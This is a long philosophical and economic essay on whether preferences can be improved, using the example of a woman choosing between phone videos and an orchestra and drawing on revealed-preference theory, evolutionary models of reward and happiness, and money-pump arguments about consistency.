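# Can human preferences be improved by changing technology and community?

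## What it means to improve a preference

A preference ranks one option, or one state of the world, above another. It may show in what a person chooses, what she says or how she feels. Economists use preferences to explain behaviour. Many economists and philosophers also use them to say what is good for people, on the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) counts this among the leading theories of well-being.

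The theory runs into trouble when wants change. Habit, parents, friends, hormones and age all seem to change what people want. Some economists have doubted this. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that new prices and new information could explain addiction and fashion without any change in tastes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists then dropped the subject. But if wants do change, people can try to change them on purpose, with tools, rules and company, and we can ask whether the new wants can be better than the old ones or only different.

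### One woman, several preferences

Ruth works office hours and spends most evenings watching short videos on her phone. She played the viola at school and wishes she wanted to play again. The amateur orchestra in her town is short of viola players and rehearses on Tuesdays, but she spends those evenings watching videos.

An observer who goes by her choices will conclude that she prefers videos to rehearsal. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Few economists went that far, but inferring preferences from choices is still common.

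Inferring what Ruth prefers from how she spends her evenings requires an assumption about how well she chooses. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), a paper prompted by recommendation software, cites a formal proof that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. Ruth's evenings could look the same whether she prefers videos and acts accordingly or prefers music and chooses badly.

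*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make revealed preferences more likely to differ from a person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. At least three apply to Ruth. The next video starts automatically, she has never played in an adult orchestra, and she would need months of practice before she could enjoy playing well.

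Figures from Laibson (2010), a co-author of that paper, show how much passive choice can matter. His lecture slides on American workplace pension plans gave participation rates for a typical firm after a year of employment. When employees had to enrol themselves, with only financial incentives to prompt them, 40% took part. Participation rose to 50% with a simple box to tick, to 70% when employees thought they had to choose one way or the other, and to 90% when they were enrolled automatically but could leave. Laibson asked his audience which of these figures showed what employees should want. The figures alone cannot settle that, because each records only what employees chose.

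One could instead ask Ruth, who might well say that she would rather play. Her answer would be a stated preference. Stated preferences have known defects too, because people do not always answer honestly and the wording of the question can sway them.

Ruth's wish to want music is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971, and Pomona College course notes on his paper distinguish between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to move you to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but who has no wish to take the drug. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Ruth resembles the addict. If she only wanted to feel drawn to music now and then, a concert ticket would be enough,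 but she wants that desire to get her out of the house on a Tuesday.

The last kind is Ruth's idealised preferences, the ones she would have under better conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described those conditions as deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe Ruth in that state, and there seems to be no easy way to work out from her present preferences what she would want in it.

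### Numbers that stand for a ranking

Economists often represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Suppose Ruth would rather see a friend than watch videos, and would rather watch videos than rehearse. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 900, 2 and −5, because only the order matters.

We need choices that involve risk to make the distances between the numbers meaningful. We can assign the evening with the friend a value of 1 and rehearsal a value of 0. We then find the probability *p* at which Ruth is indifferent between a certain video evening and a lottery that gives her the evening with the friend with probability *p* and rehearsal otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the video evening is also worth *p*. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.8, the video evening has a value of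 0.8, four fifths of the way from rehearsal to the evening with the friend. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

Ruth doesn't need to know these numbers, because they are derived from her rankings. If her rankings obey certain axioms, there is a function that represents them. If she cannot rank some pair of options, no such function captures her preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think this is common. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that the values may not be measurable on a common scale.

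Scholars disagree about what a preference like Ruth's is. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) holds that a preference in economics is a person's own judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered, and he calls the revealed-preference theory untenable. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) takes the opposing view that economics needs no such explicit definition. The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to improve preferences. If the orchestra books Ruth in every week unless she cancels, and she stops cancelling, her preference has changed in the sense of a pattern of choice. But if a preference is a judgement, the booking may have changed only where she spends her Tuesdays.

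Preferences are coherent when they are free of conflicts such as cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule against cycles is the best known of the axioms that a ranking must obey. Ruth prefers seeing her friend to watching videos, for the company, and watching videos to rehearsing, for the ease. If she also prefers rehearsing to seeing her friend, because it leaves her with something to show for the evening, her preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because the number assigned to seeing her friend would have to be higher than itself.

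The standard argument that cycles are a defect uses a stamp collector with the same pattern of preferences. She owns stamp A and pays a dealer 10 cents to swap it for C, 10 more to swap C for B, and 10 more to get A back, each time because she prefers the new stamp. She is now 30 cents poorer. The argument works only if she can trade her options against money and will always pay something for a swap she prefers, whatever she has already paid, and both assumptions are open to challenge.

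Suppose Ruth accepts the argument and wants to repair her preferences. Reversing any one of the three comparisons breaks the circle and leaves a coherent ranking, with a different option on top each time. If she reverses her preference for rehearsal over her friend, her friend ranks first. If she reverses her preference for her friend over videos, videos rank first. If she reverses her preference for videos over rehearsal, rehearsal ranks first and she should join the orchestra.

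### Closing the gap between wants and the world

Philosophers sometimes contrast beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken and should change, but a person whose desire does not match the world ordinarily tries to change the world instead. For Ruth, this might mean getting a better phone, a shorter working day or a feed with more of the videos she likes, while her wants stay the same.

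She could instead try to change her wants directly, through resolve, hypnosis or some future drug that made scales enjoyable. This might not work. The philosopher Elijah Millgram described a car salesman who makes himself prefer his brand's useless accessories so that he can sell more of them. The dealership lays him off and offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers how he came by his preference and declines to act on it, so Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. He may be right, but the salesman lost his reason for wanting the accessories when he lost his job. Ruth wants to want music because of something about music, and that reason would remain even when she remembered how she had acquired the desire.

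The remaining way is to change a person's surroundings so that their preferences change as a result. Ruth joins the orchestra for one term, leaves her phone in a drawer and spends time with people who talk about bowing. Franklin and colleagues sketch how this might work in a preliminary causal diagram, which they assembled from earlier studies but did not test as a whole. In it, surroundings influence behaviour, skill and preference, practice builds skill, and people on average like what comes more easily to them. Behaviour and preference affect each other, and behaviour often changes first. So Ruth could start going to rehearsals before she wanted to. A few bad rehearsals might make her a slightly better player, which would make the next ones less of a chore.

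Ruth's phone already creates the same loop. The software learns from what she watches what holds her attention, and what it shows her next strengthens that taste. Outside influences therefore shape her wants even if nobody deliberately changes her surroundings, which weakens the objection that deliberate change is suspect merely because it comes from outside.

Ruth could also close the gap between what she wants and what she wants to want by no longer wishing she were a musician. She would then have her videos without regrets, although there is an old dispute about whether people gain anything by reducing their wishes to fit what they have.

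### Four standards, and where they part

Calling any of these changes an improvement requires a standard. People who argue about this use at least four, often without saying which.

Coherence is the least demanding standard, and followers of David Hume accept little else. They think reason can fault a want for conflicting with other wants or for resting on a false belief, but cannot fault a basic want in itself. As Ruth's circle showed, a ranking with videos on top can be as coherent as one with the orchestra on top. If the trouble is her nagging wish to be different, the easiest way to restore coherence may be to drop that wish.

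Better information is a stronger test. Heathwood gives the case of a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. The usual response is that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew, and vividly appreciated, all the facts that are not value judgements. If Ruth could experience in advance exactly what two years in the orchestra would be like, with the draughty hall, the endless tuning and the exasperated conductor, she might find that she prefers the videos after all.

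The foretaste might instead thrill her, which raises a different problem. James Griffin illustrates it with caviar. He might want caviar if he were fully informed about its taste, but giving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would not benefit him. Similarly, an informed Ruth might long for a season of Brahms that would bore the actual Ruth. Some philosophers therefore prefer to ask an ideal adviser, an imagined, fully informed version of a person who says what the actual person should want.

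Music does better on reflective endorsement, because Ruth wishes she wanted it. She might still wish this after the dismal foretaste, since people do wish they were the sort who put up with draughty halls. But a second-order preference is not necessarily wiser than any other, and Ruth may have picked hers up from a mother who thought television vulgar. The Pomona College notes invite students to look for cases in which a person would be freer if she acted on the desire she wishes she did not have. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

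By the last standard, a preference is better if it is aimed at something that is good regardless of what Ruth or anyone else thinks. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Heathwood sees no reason why full information must rid him of this aim, and Rawls doesn't say that the man's wants conflict or that he disowns them. Anyone who still thinks that he is missing something is relying on goods that do not depend on desire, of which knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. If making music with other people is such a good, Ruth's preference would improve when she joined the orchestra, even if she had never wished for it and a full foretaste had put her off. The chief objection is that it is hard to see how a person benefits from something that never appeals to her. The standard also may not favour the orchestra, because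 a list of goods that includes friendship could put the evening with her friend first.

### Whether improvement has an end point

Improving a person's preferences would have a clear end point if she already had one complete ranking of her options that haste and ignorance kept her from seeing. Some gaps in people's preferences may fit this description and have exactly one right way to be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes gaps that a person could fill in several ways, where nothing determines the outcome in advance.

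The second description looks more apt if preferences are a collection of responses, some evolved and others learned at school, at work and from a phone. Evolution did not give people a single goal to maximise, and several writers believe that such a collection contains no hidden ranking for reflection to uncover. The psychologist John Payne and his co-workers argued that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, partly from the way the question is put. Robert Nozick held that a person who weighs reasons assigns their weights rather than discovering them.

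Moving up a level does not obviously help. If Ruth's wish to want music can correct her taste for videos, a third-order preference might correct that wish, and there is no clear level at which to stop. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt later raised this kind of question about higher-order wants, and answered it by appealing to what a person wholeheartedly identifies with. That gives a stopping place, but it is one more attitude that Ruth might have formed differently in different company. Idealising her preferences has the same problem. Arneson wanted her to be calm, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are moved. Ruth might give one answer while listing pros and cons at her kitchen table and another while in tears at a concert, and choosing between them takes a further preference.

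Objective goods, if there are any, would provide an end point outside people's preferences, but people would have to agree on what those goods are. A small change can be an improvement without an end point. Ruth may be better off in the orchestra than on the sofa even if there is no best possible Ruth, just as one knife can be sharper than another even if there is no sharpest possible knife. Long chains of change are harder to judge. Ruth joins the orchestra and is glad. She then wants to practise every night and is glad of that too. After a few years she wants to give up her job for the viola and finds her old friends dull. She endorsed every step just after taking it, but she might have been appalled if she had seen the end result before she joined.

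## Why evolution did not give people one goal to maximise

Economists usually take preferences as given. Burnham (2023) objects that biologists know natural selection shaped them in people, as in all other animals. Natural selection spreads the genes that leave the most copies, so each of Ruth's wants might at first seem to be a rough attempt at reproductive success. A better want would then be one that serves reproductive success better, which would give her preferences the end point they lacked.

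The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. An organism executes it by responding as its ancestors did, whether or not the response still helps it reproduce. In a longer passage, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a specific situation, because it works only through what happened, on average, to those who carried a trait.

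Taste is the usual example. If taste adjusted to maximise reproductive success, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would come to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they don't. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains that sugar and fat were scarce and critical fifty thousand years ago, and that people still have the taste buds that led their ancestors to them.

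In a companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky gives two reasons why evolution did not produce a creature that wanted only descendants and used intelligence to work out the rest. Such a creature would eat because it knew that food was necessary for having descendants, without any separate wish to eat. First, it would need to know what leads to descendants, and people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Second, rewards came long before reasoning. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. Early brains could not foresee all that, but they could learn to return to whatever tasted good. When human ancestors later began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Selection proceeds by small changes, and adding planning to the old rewards was a much smaller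 change than replacing them all with a single goal.

This account is a reconstruction, not an experimental result, but people's use of contraception fits it well. If people wanted only descendants, they would have no reason to have sex that couldn't produce them.

### Why eating has a reward of its own

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, modelled the point about knowledge formally. In their model, someone must decide whether to eat food that is risky to get. She survives to reproduce with probability *p* if she eats and *q* if she abstains. She knows neither probability, so she estimates each from a noisy signal. The crucial assumption is that she must use the same rule to convert every signal into an estimate. Natural selection can easily make people like carrots a little more, but it cannot easily give them knowledge of which kinds of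 evidence to trust.

Success gives her a utility of 1 and failure gives her 0. Eating adds a utility of *y*, whatever happens afterwards. Let *d* be her estimate of *p* − *q*, the advantage of eating. She eats whenever *y* + *d* is greater than 0.

Samuelson and Swinkels then look for the value of *y* that produces the most successes, since people with that value would come to dominate the population. She is undecided when *d* = −*y*, and the best *y* makes the true average advantage of eating zero in those cases. If she judges these close calls correctly, *y* should be 0. She would then take no pleasure in food and would eat because she understood that it helped. If she misjudges them, a reward for eating can correct the error.

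One of their examples shows the size of the effect. Suppose *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and she observes it exactly. Abstaining always succeeds one time in three, but her signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When her estimate of the advantage is *t*, the true advantage averages 1/6 + *t*/2. We set *t* = −*y* and look for the point where this is zero:

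1/6 − *y*/2 = 0, so *y* = 1/3.

She succeeds 50% of the time without any reward for eating, and about 52.5% with a reward of 1/3. With perfect knowledge, she would succeed 55.6% of the time. A reward of 1 would make her eat every time, and her success rate would fall back to 50%.

The pleasure of eating in this model makes up for a mistake rather than measuring how good eating is. If we correct the mistake and tell her that abstaining always succeeds one time in three, she will compare *p* + 1/3 with 1/3 and eat every time. Samuelson and Swinkels do not work out this case, but it follows from their numbers that her success rate drops to 50%, lower than before the correction. Her total utility, counting the pleasure of eating, rises from about 0.78 to 0.83. Better information leaves her more satisfied but less successful because she still has a want that was useful only while she was misinformed.

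The model also explains temptation. People often know a fair amount about whether a hunting trip is worth the danger, but much less about whether it is safe to pass up a steak in front of them. A single taste for steak cannot suit both decisions, so it would help to add a penalty for leaving food in plain view. In another of the paper's examples, the best reward for eating is 1/8 and the best penalty is 1/4, so the total push towards food in view is 3/8.

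Someone built like this is happiest when the cashews are in the pantry. If they are on the table, she would rather eat them than look at them and abstain. Ruth is likewise better off with her phone in the drawer, even on evenings when she would have resisted it. So the satisfaction she gets from an evening with the viola depends on what else is within reach.

### Why happiness resets

Samuelson and Swinkels put no limit on how strong a feeling can be or how finely a person can compare feelings. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) adds both limits. In its model, a gatherer chooses where to look for fruit, and her harvest depends on her choice and on luck. Her happiness then lies between 0 and 1, because a finite brain can produce only so much reward. She cannot tell two plans apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

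Either limit would do little harm by itself. If happiness had no ceiling, it could rise so steeply with the harvest that she would notice even a tiny difference. If she could detect any difference in happiness, any scale on which more fruit felt better would work. With both limits, happiness can rise steeply only over a narrow range of harvests, so that range has to be where the differences matter most. Rayo and Becker prove that the best scale is a single step, with happiness at 1 if her harvest reaches a benchmark and 0 if it falls short. As she gets better at detecting small differences, the benchmark approaches the harvest she could expect from her best available choice.

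Suppose one hillside yields 15 kg on average and another yields 12 kg, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 kg. If happiness rose by 0.01 per kilogram, the hillsides would give a person average happiness of 0.15 and 0.12. She would not notice the difference if she could only detect gaps of 0.05. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 15 kg, her expected happiness would equal her chance of reaching 15 kg, which is 50% on the better hillside and 16% on the worse one, a gap she could easily detect.

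Suppose that a wet year raises the averages to 45 kg and 42 kg. With the step still at 15 kg, she is almost certain to be happy on either hillside, so she cannot choose between them. If the step moves to 45 kg, her chances return to 50% and 16%, and she is happy as often as before even though she brings home three times as much fruit.

The benchmark should use everything that helps to predict her harvest, including her own past and her neighbours' luck. In one version of the model, today's benchmark is her harvest yesterday plus the change in her neighbours' average since yesterday. Suppose she and her neighbours all gathered 10 kg yesterday. Today she gathers 14 kg and they average 16 kg. Her benchmark is 10 + (16 − 10) = 16 kg, so she is unhappy with a harvest that would have delighted her the day before. If everybody gathers the same amounts tomorrow, her benchmark will be 14 + (16 − 16)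 = 14 kg, and she will be content again because she has got used to her neighbours' success as well as her own.

Whether people can maximise satisfaction depends on what the word means. If it means a feeling, more fruit will not raise its long-run average, because only luck changes the feeling. If it means getting what one prefers, more fruit helps, because the gatherer always ranks 45 kg above 15 kg. Rayo and Becker distinguish the two and see the feeling as a device for producing the ranking. They also discuss a possible loophole. If the benchmark depends only on past harvests, she could gather less now and enjoy steadily rising harvests later. She would gain nothing by this if the benchmark depends on what she could have gathered.

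The model shows that selection could have favoured such a benchmark, not that it did. The all-or-nothing step depends on the assumption that extreme feelings place no burden on the body, and Rayo and Becker get a smoother curve when they drop it. The published version (Rayo and Becker, 2007) keeps the central claim that evolution favours a happiness that measures success in relative terms.

People don't seem to foresee the reset. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, cite psychologists' reports that people routinely overestimate the satisfaction their choices will bring. They argue that this too may be an evolutionary solution, because someone who correctly anticipated how her feelings would adjust might make worse choices between present and future. Wanting something other than money may not prevent the reset either. Clark (2007) reports in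 *Happiness, Habits and High Rank* that comparison and habituation occur in a variety of economic and social activities.

Later models support parts of this account and complicate others. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that losing effect with repetition is a fundamental property of rewards, although most models of reinforcement treat their effect as stable. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), which is based on reinforcement learning, separates two comparisons people make, one with what they had come to expect and one with what they aspire to. *Subjective functions* (2025) links habituation to prediction error, the difference between the reward someone expected and the reward she got. Once she has reached a goal, pursuing it produces less prediction error, so her incentive fades. The paper cites a 2014 gambling experiment in which recent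 prediction errors strongly predicted how happy players said they were from moment to moment. This result is close to what Rayo and Becker's model would predict.

*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that the reset is complete. It distinguishes habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens, from full adaptation, in which the response to a constant stimulus eventually disappears. In its simplest model of habituation, the response to a constant stimulus generally settles above zero. The model describes responding systems in general and was not built to explain happiness, but it shows that we cannot infer from the fading thrill of each new purchase that a lasting improvement, such as a quieter home, will eventually make no difference.

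Other people's good fortune might also make a person happier. *The pursuit of happiness* (2025), which is unrelated to the 2022 paper of the same title, models a person's happiness as depending on her own payoffs, her status and the happiness of the people she deals with. People in a group can then make each other happier, so cheerful fellow players could lift Ruth's mood even if she were the worst violist in the orchestra. Rayo and Becker's gatherer responds to her neighbours' harvests but not to their happiness, and their success initially makes her feel worse. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the community.

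### Responding to the cue alone

An evolved response depends on a cue, such as sweetness, that used to accompany something useful, such as calories. The cue can also occur without the useful thing, as the zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers showed in birds in the middle of the twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. When Tinbergen offered chicks a thin red rod with white bands, they pecked at it more than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher given the choice tried to brood a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

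Selection had shaped the chick's response only to the bills that chicks encountered. A preference for redder, thinner and more sharply marked objects worked well enough for those bills. No chick had starved from pecking at a banded rod, so nothing had limited the preference.

People can make supernormal stimuli. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. A manufacturer who tries different recipes and keeps whichever sells best will tend to arrive at the strongest cue, even without knowing what it once indicated. The software on Ruth's phone finds videos in much the same way. People once learned about those they lived among from their faces, jokes and quarrels, but Ruth can now spend all evening watching strangers quarrel and learn nothing about anyone she will meet.

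Yudkowsky likes chocolate and wishes it were less harmful. He would accept a change in either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. Changing his biochemistry would change a preference, and one reader of his essay claimed to have done something similar without technology. The reader chewed sweets for 15 minutes a day for three days, spitting them out, and says he then lost his taste for chocolate for more than a year. Another reader suggested that the spitting had disgusted him. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a response to a strong cue may be easier to change than we would expect from its ancient origin.

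A cue can also be good without the thing it originally came with. Couples who use contraception get pleasure and closeness without children, and many of them wanted exactly that. Yudkowsky gives recordings of Bach as another example. So whether Ruth is missing out by watching her videos depends on what she wants from them, which biology does not determine.

### Whether the origin of a preference matters

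Evolution did not shape people's preferences to be maximised, but it does not follow that people should not try to maximise the satisfaction of those preferences. That would follow only if people should use what they inherited solely in the way its history fitted it for. Nobody believes this about hands, which did not evolve for playing the viola. The same premise would imply that if evolution had given people a single wish for as many descendants as possible, they should maximise that, but having evolved such a wish would not oblige them to.

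The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point when he attacked attempts to define "good" as some other property, including evolutionary progress. An essay in The New Atlantis recalls that his student C. D. Broad wrote in 1944 that he could not see how evolutionary theory bore directly on whether any experience was intrinsically good or bad. Yudkowsky agrees. People find a life devoted to copying genes dull because evolution also gave them tastes for novelty and complexity, and he does not think their origin undermines them.

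The reply is a reason not to dismiss evolved preferences, but it is not a reason to endorse them. A love of sweetness is natural, but that is no more a reason to indulge it than to suppress it.

The origin of an urge does, however, affect how far people can trust it, because an urge that evolved under one set of conditions may mislead under another. Samuelson and Swinkels give a strong urge some weight, as evidence that an action used to help people survive and reproduce, or that people used to misjudge its value. They would trust a pregnant woman's new distaste for certain foods, since some of these turn out to contain toxins that can reach the fetus, but not the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because the risk of famine has changed. Where people do not share the goal that selection served, as with sex, Samuelson and Swinkels see no need to infer from the pleasure that the act is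 good for those people.

The eating example shows how badly an urge can fail when conditions change. Suppose food becomes plentiful and abstaining now succeeds nine times in ten, with everything else as before. The best reward for eating, 1 − 2*q*, falls from 1/3 to −0.8, so she should now find the food repellent. If she keeps the old reward, she will succeed about 65% of the time, compared with 90% if she refused every offer.

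This calculation relies on a separate measure of success. We can check an appetite against health, but it is less clear what we could check Ruth's enjoyment of Brahms against. People who believe that some things are good whether or not anyone desires them can say we should check it against those goods, but they face a problem that the philosopher Sharon Street set out in 2006. If natural selection shaped people's sense of what is good, and favoured whatever helped them to reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that sense matched these independent goods. People who reject such goods avoid the problem, but they can call Ruth's enjoyment unreliable only if it misleads her about something else she cares about.

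They can still say that her responses conflict. An ancestral meal that tasted sweet usually also filled the stomach, nourished the body and was eaten with others, so people could respond to all of these without weighing them against one another. Technology can now supply each one separately and in quantities that no ancestor encountered. The responses may then favour [very different extremes](#), and people have no evolved ranking of which should take priority.

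## What happens when preferences are made consistent and pushed to extremes

People did not inherit a single ranking of their wants, so someone who wanted better preferences might try to build one. She would remove the conflicts among her wants and then pursue whatever ranked highest.

### The case for consistency

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a dean in 1955 with three contracts for a recruit. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, since each time she gets a better title for only slightly less money. But she also prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. If she starts with A, the dean, like the stamp dealer, can charge her $20 for each swap, from A to C, then to B and back to A. She ends up with the contract she started with and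 $60 poorer.

A recruit who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. She would see that if she accepted B, she would go on to pay for A. She prefers C to having A and less money, so she would stop at C, having paid once for something she wanted.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. Suppose the dean announces them all in advance. First, she can pay $20 to keep A for good. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, to swap A for C. Any offer she accepts is final. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A less $20, and if A's advantage over B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays. She has paid for a contract she already had and could have kept for free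 by refusing all three offers. With more rounds, Gustafsson can get her to pay more than $1,000,000, provided that her preferences stay the same when all the options improve by the same small sum.

Few people meet such a dean, but people can do the same thing to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, some patterns of preference can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serve her lasting concerns very badly. Ruth's preferences also form a circle. She could pay a guest fee at the orchestra to avoid seeing her friend, skip the rehearsal to watch videos, and then take a taxi to her friend's house after all.

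The recruit's obvious defence is to decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that. Gustafsson thinks this protects her money but doesn't justify her circular preferences. If she still prefers C when the last offer comes, keeping to the plan means choosing against what she wants at that moment, all things considered. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C, she is safe only because her preferences are no longer circular. His argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, and someone who sees a point in keeping resolutions may not accept that.

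Another defence is that she may enjoy going round the cycle. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been cheated by the airline. *A confusion about preference orderings* makes the same point about someone who is content to go round for ever, because she may like the whole history rather than any one stage of it. Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they pleased, no series of choices would count as irrational. He allows outcomes to be distinguished only where it is rational to care about the difference. This restriction seems fair, but it requires a view about what is worth caring about, and people who appeal to consistency usually hope to avoid relying on one.

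### What inconsistency costs in practice

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers. Suppose coffee costs $4 a packet and tea $2, and a household buys three packets of coffee and one of tea for $14. The next month the prices are reversed, and it buys one packet of coffee and three of tea, again for $14. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost it $10. A trader who bought each basket in the month it cost $10 and sold it to the household in the month it cost $14 would make $8 on sales of $28, or 29%.

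Echenique and colleagues looked for such patterns in the food purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993, and found at least one in 396 of them. The amounts the trader could have extracted were mostly small, centring on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household with average spending. The trader is hypothetical, so households did not actually lose this money, and errors in the recorded prices could account for the whole pattern. More importantly, a household that had stopped liking coffee would also look inconsistent, so purchases alone cannot distinguish inconsistent preferences from changed ones.

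Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that even a small loss from conflicting preferences gives an AI system some reason to change them. Most of the argument applies to anyone who has conflicting wants and can notice them. Her example is a program that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had at $5. If it also prefers its owner to have money, that preference gives it a reason to revise the others.

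The pressure to change comes from conflict, which may not be visible in behaviour. Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The couples look the same to an observer, but the deadlocked couple will probably drive off sooner or later. We can't predict from the conflict alone whether they will end up at the mountain or the sea.

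Grace concedes as much in a note, writing that the right way to correct incoherent preferences is not obviously well defined and may not exist. She guesses that people will end up near where they started. Someone who wavers over trading between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. But this does not help Ruth, whose circular preferences could be fixed by any of three equally small changes, each ranking a different evening first. Grace also doubts whether an incoherent creature should, by its own lights, want to reform. The recruit thought each of her payments to the dean was worth it. And the pressure to become consistent cannot be very strong, because people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years.

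In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Stuart Armstrong would leave many inconsistencies in human preferences alone, because he fears losing a real preference more than keeping a bias by mistake. He also thinks quirks do little harm, and compares them to a single clumsy regulation. If a government caps the price of bread and does nothing else, bakers make smaller loaves and more cake, and the economy loses a little efficiency. Similarly, people dislike weighing lives against money, so health services do it through procedures that spare any individual the decision. Armstrong admits that some quirks do a lot of harm, such as the fear of flying and the obsession with terrorism, and he calls his own analogy weak.

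The bread example also shows a danger in serving preferences as cheaply as possible. Shoppers wanted cheap bread, but sellers got around the rule by shrinking the loaves, so shoppers didn't get what they wanted. Anyone who serves Ruth's quirks this way has to know which of her odd preferences are only quirks.

### Options that no single ranking can hold

Preferences can also have gaps. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist doesn't prefer either, but she isn't indifferent. If she were, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law, but it doesn't.

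No utility function can represent her preferences, because any numbers would imply a preference she doesn't have. If the number for law were higher, she would prefer law, and if it were lower, she would prefer the clarinet. If the numbers were equal, law with the extra $1,000 would score higher than the clarinet, and she would prefer it. Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang, another philosopher, thinks they can still be compared as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The dispute matters little to anyone hoping for a single ranking, because a ranking by numbers can't represent incommensurability or parity.

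*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) distinguishes two readings of the example. The woman in it may have no preference between the careers, or it may be indeterminate which preference she has. Some writers extend the second possibility to morality as a whole and call this moral indefinability.

Gaps may seem to expose people to the dean as well. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) uses the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you have a gap between them, so you prefer neither, and a dollar more or less doesn't change that. If you start with the egg, you might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since in neither trade do you prefer what you give up. You would then have the egg you started with and one dollar less.

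But your preferences didn't force you to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have traded the egg for the album, you may keep the album, but you may not accept the egg minus a dollar. If you know the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and your preferences contain no cycles, the policy protects you from every money pump of this kind and never makes you act against a preference.

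Gustafsson objects to letting past options count, arguing that the egg is a sunk cost once it has gone. He has designed a longer series of offers that would trap a cautious person who looks only at what is still available. The disagreement is over whether people may take their own earlier choices into account. Most of us would find it natural to refuse an egg we had just given up if we were offered it back on terms a dollar worse, so Thornley's policy hardly seems irrational.

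The mathematics doesn't settle this, though it is often thought to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices maximise expected utility exactly when her preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out gaps. Thornley points out that their theorem isn't about losing money. The claim that people who violate the axioms lose out needs separate arguments with their own assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume that there are no gaps.

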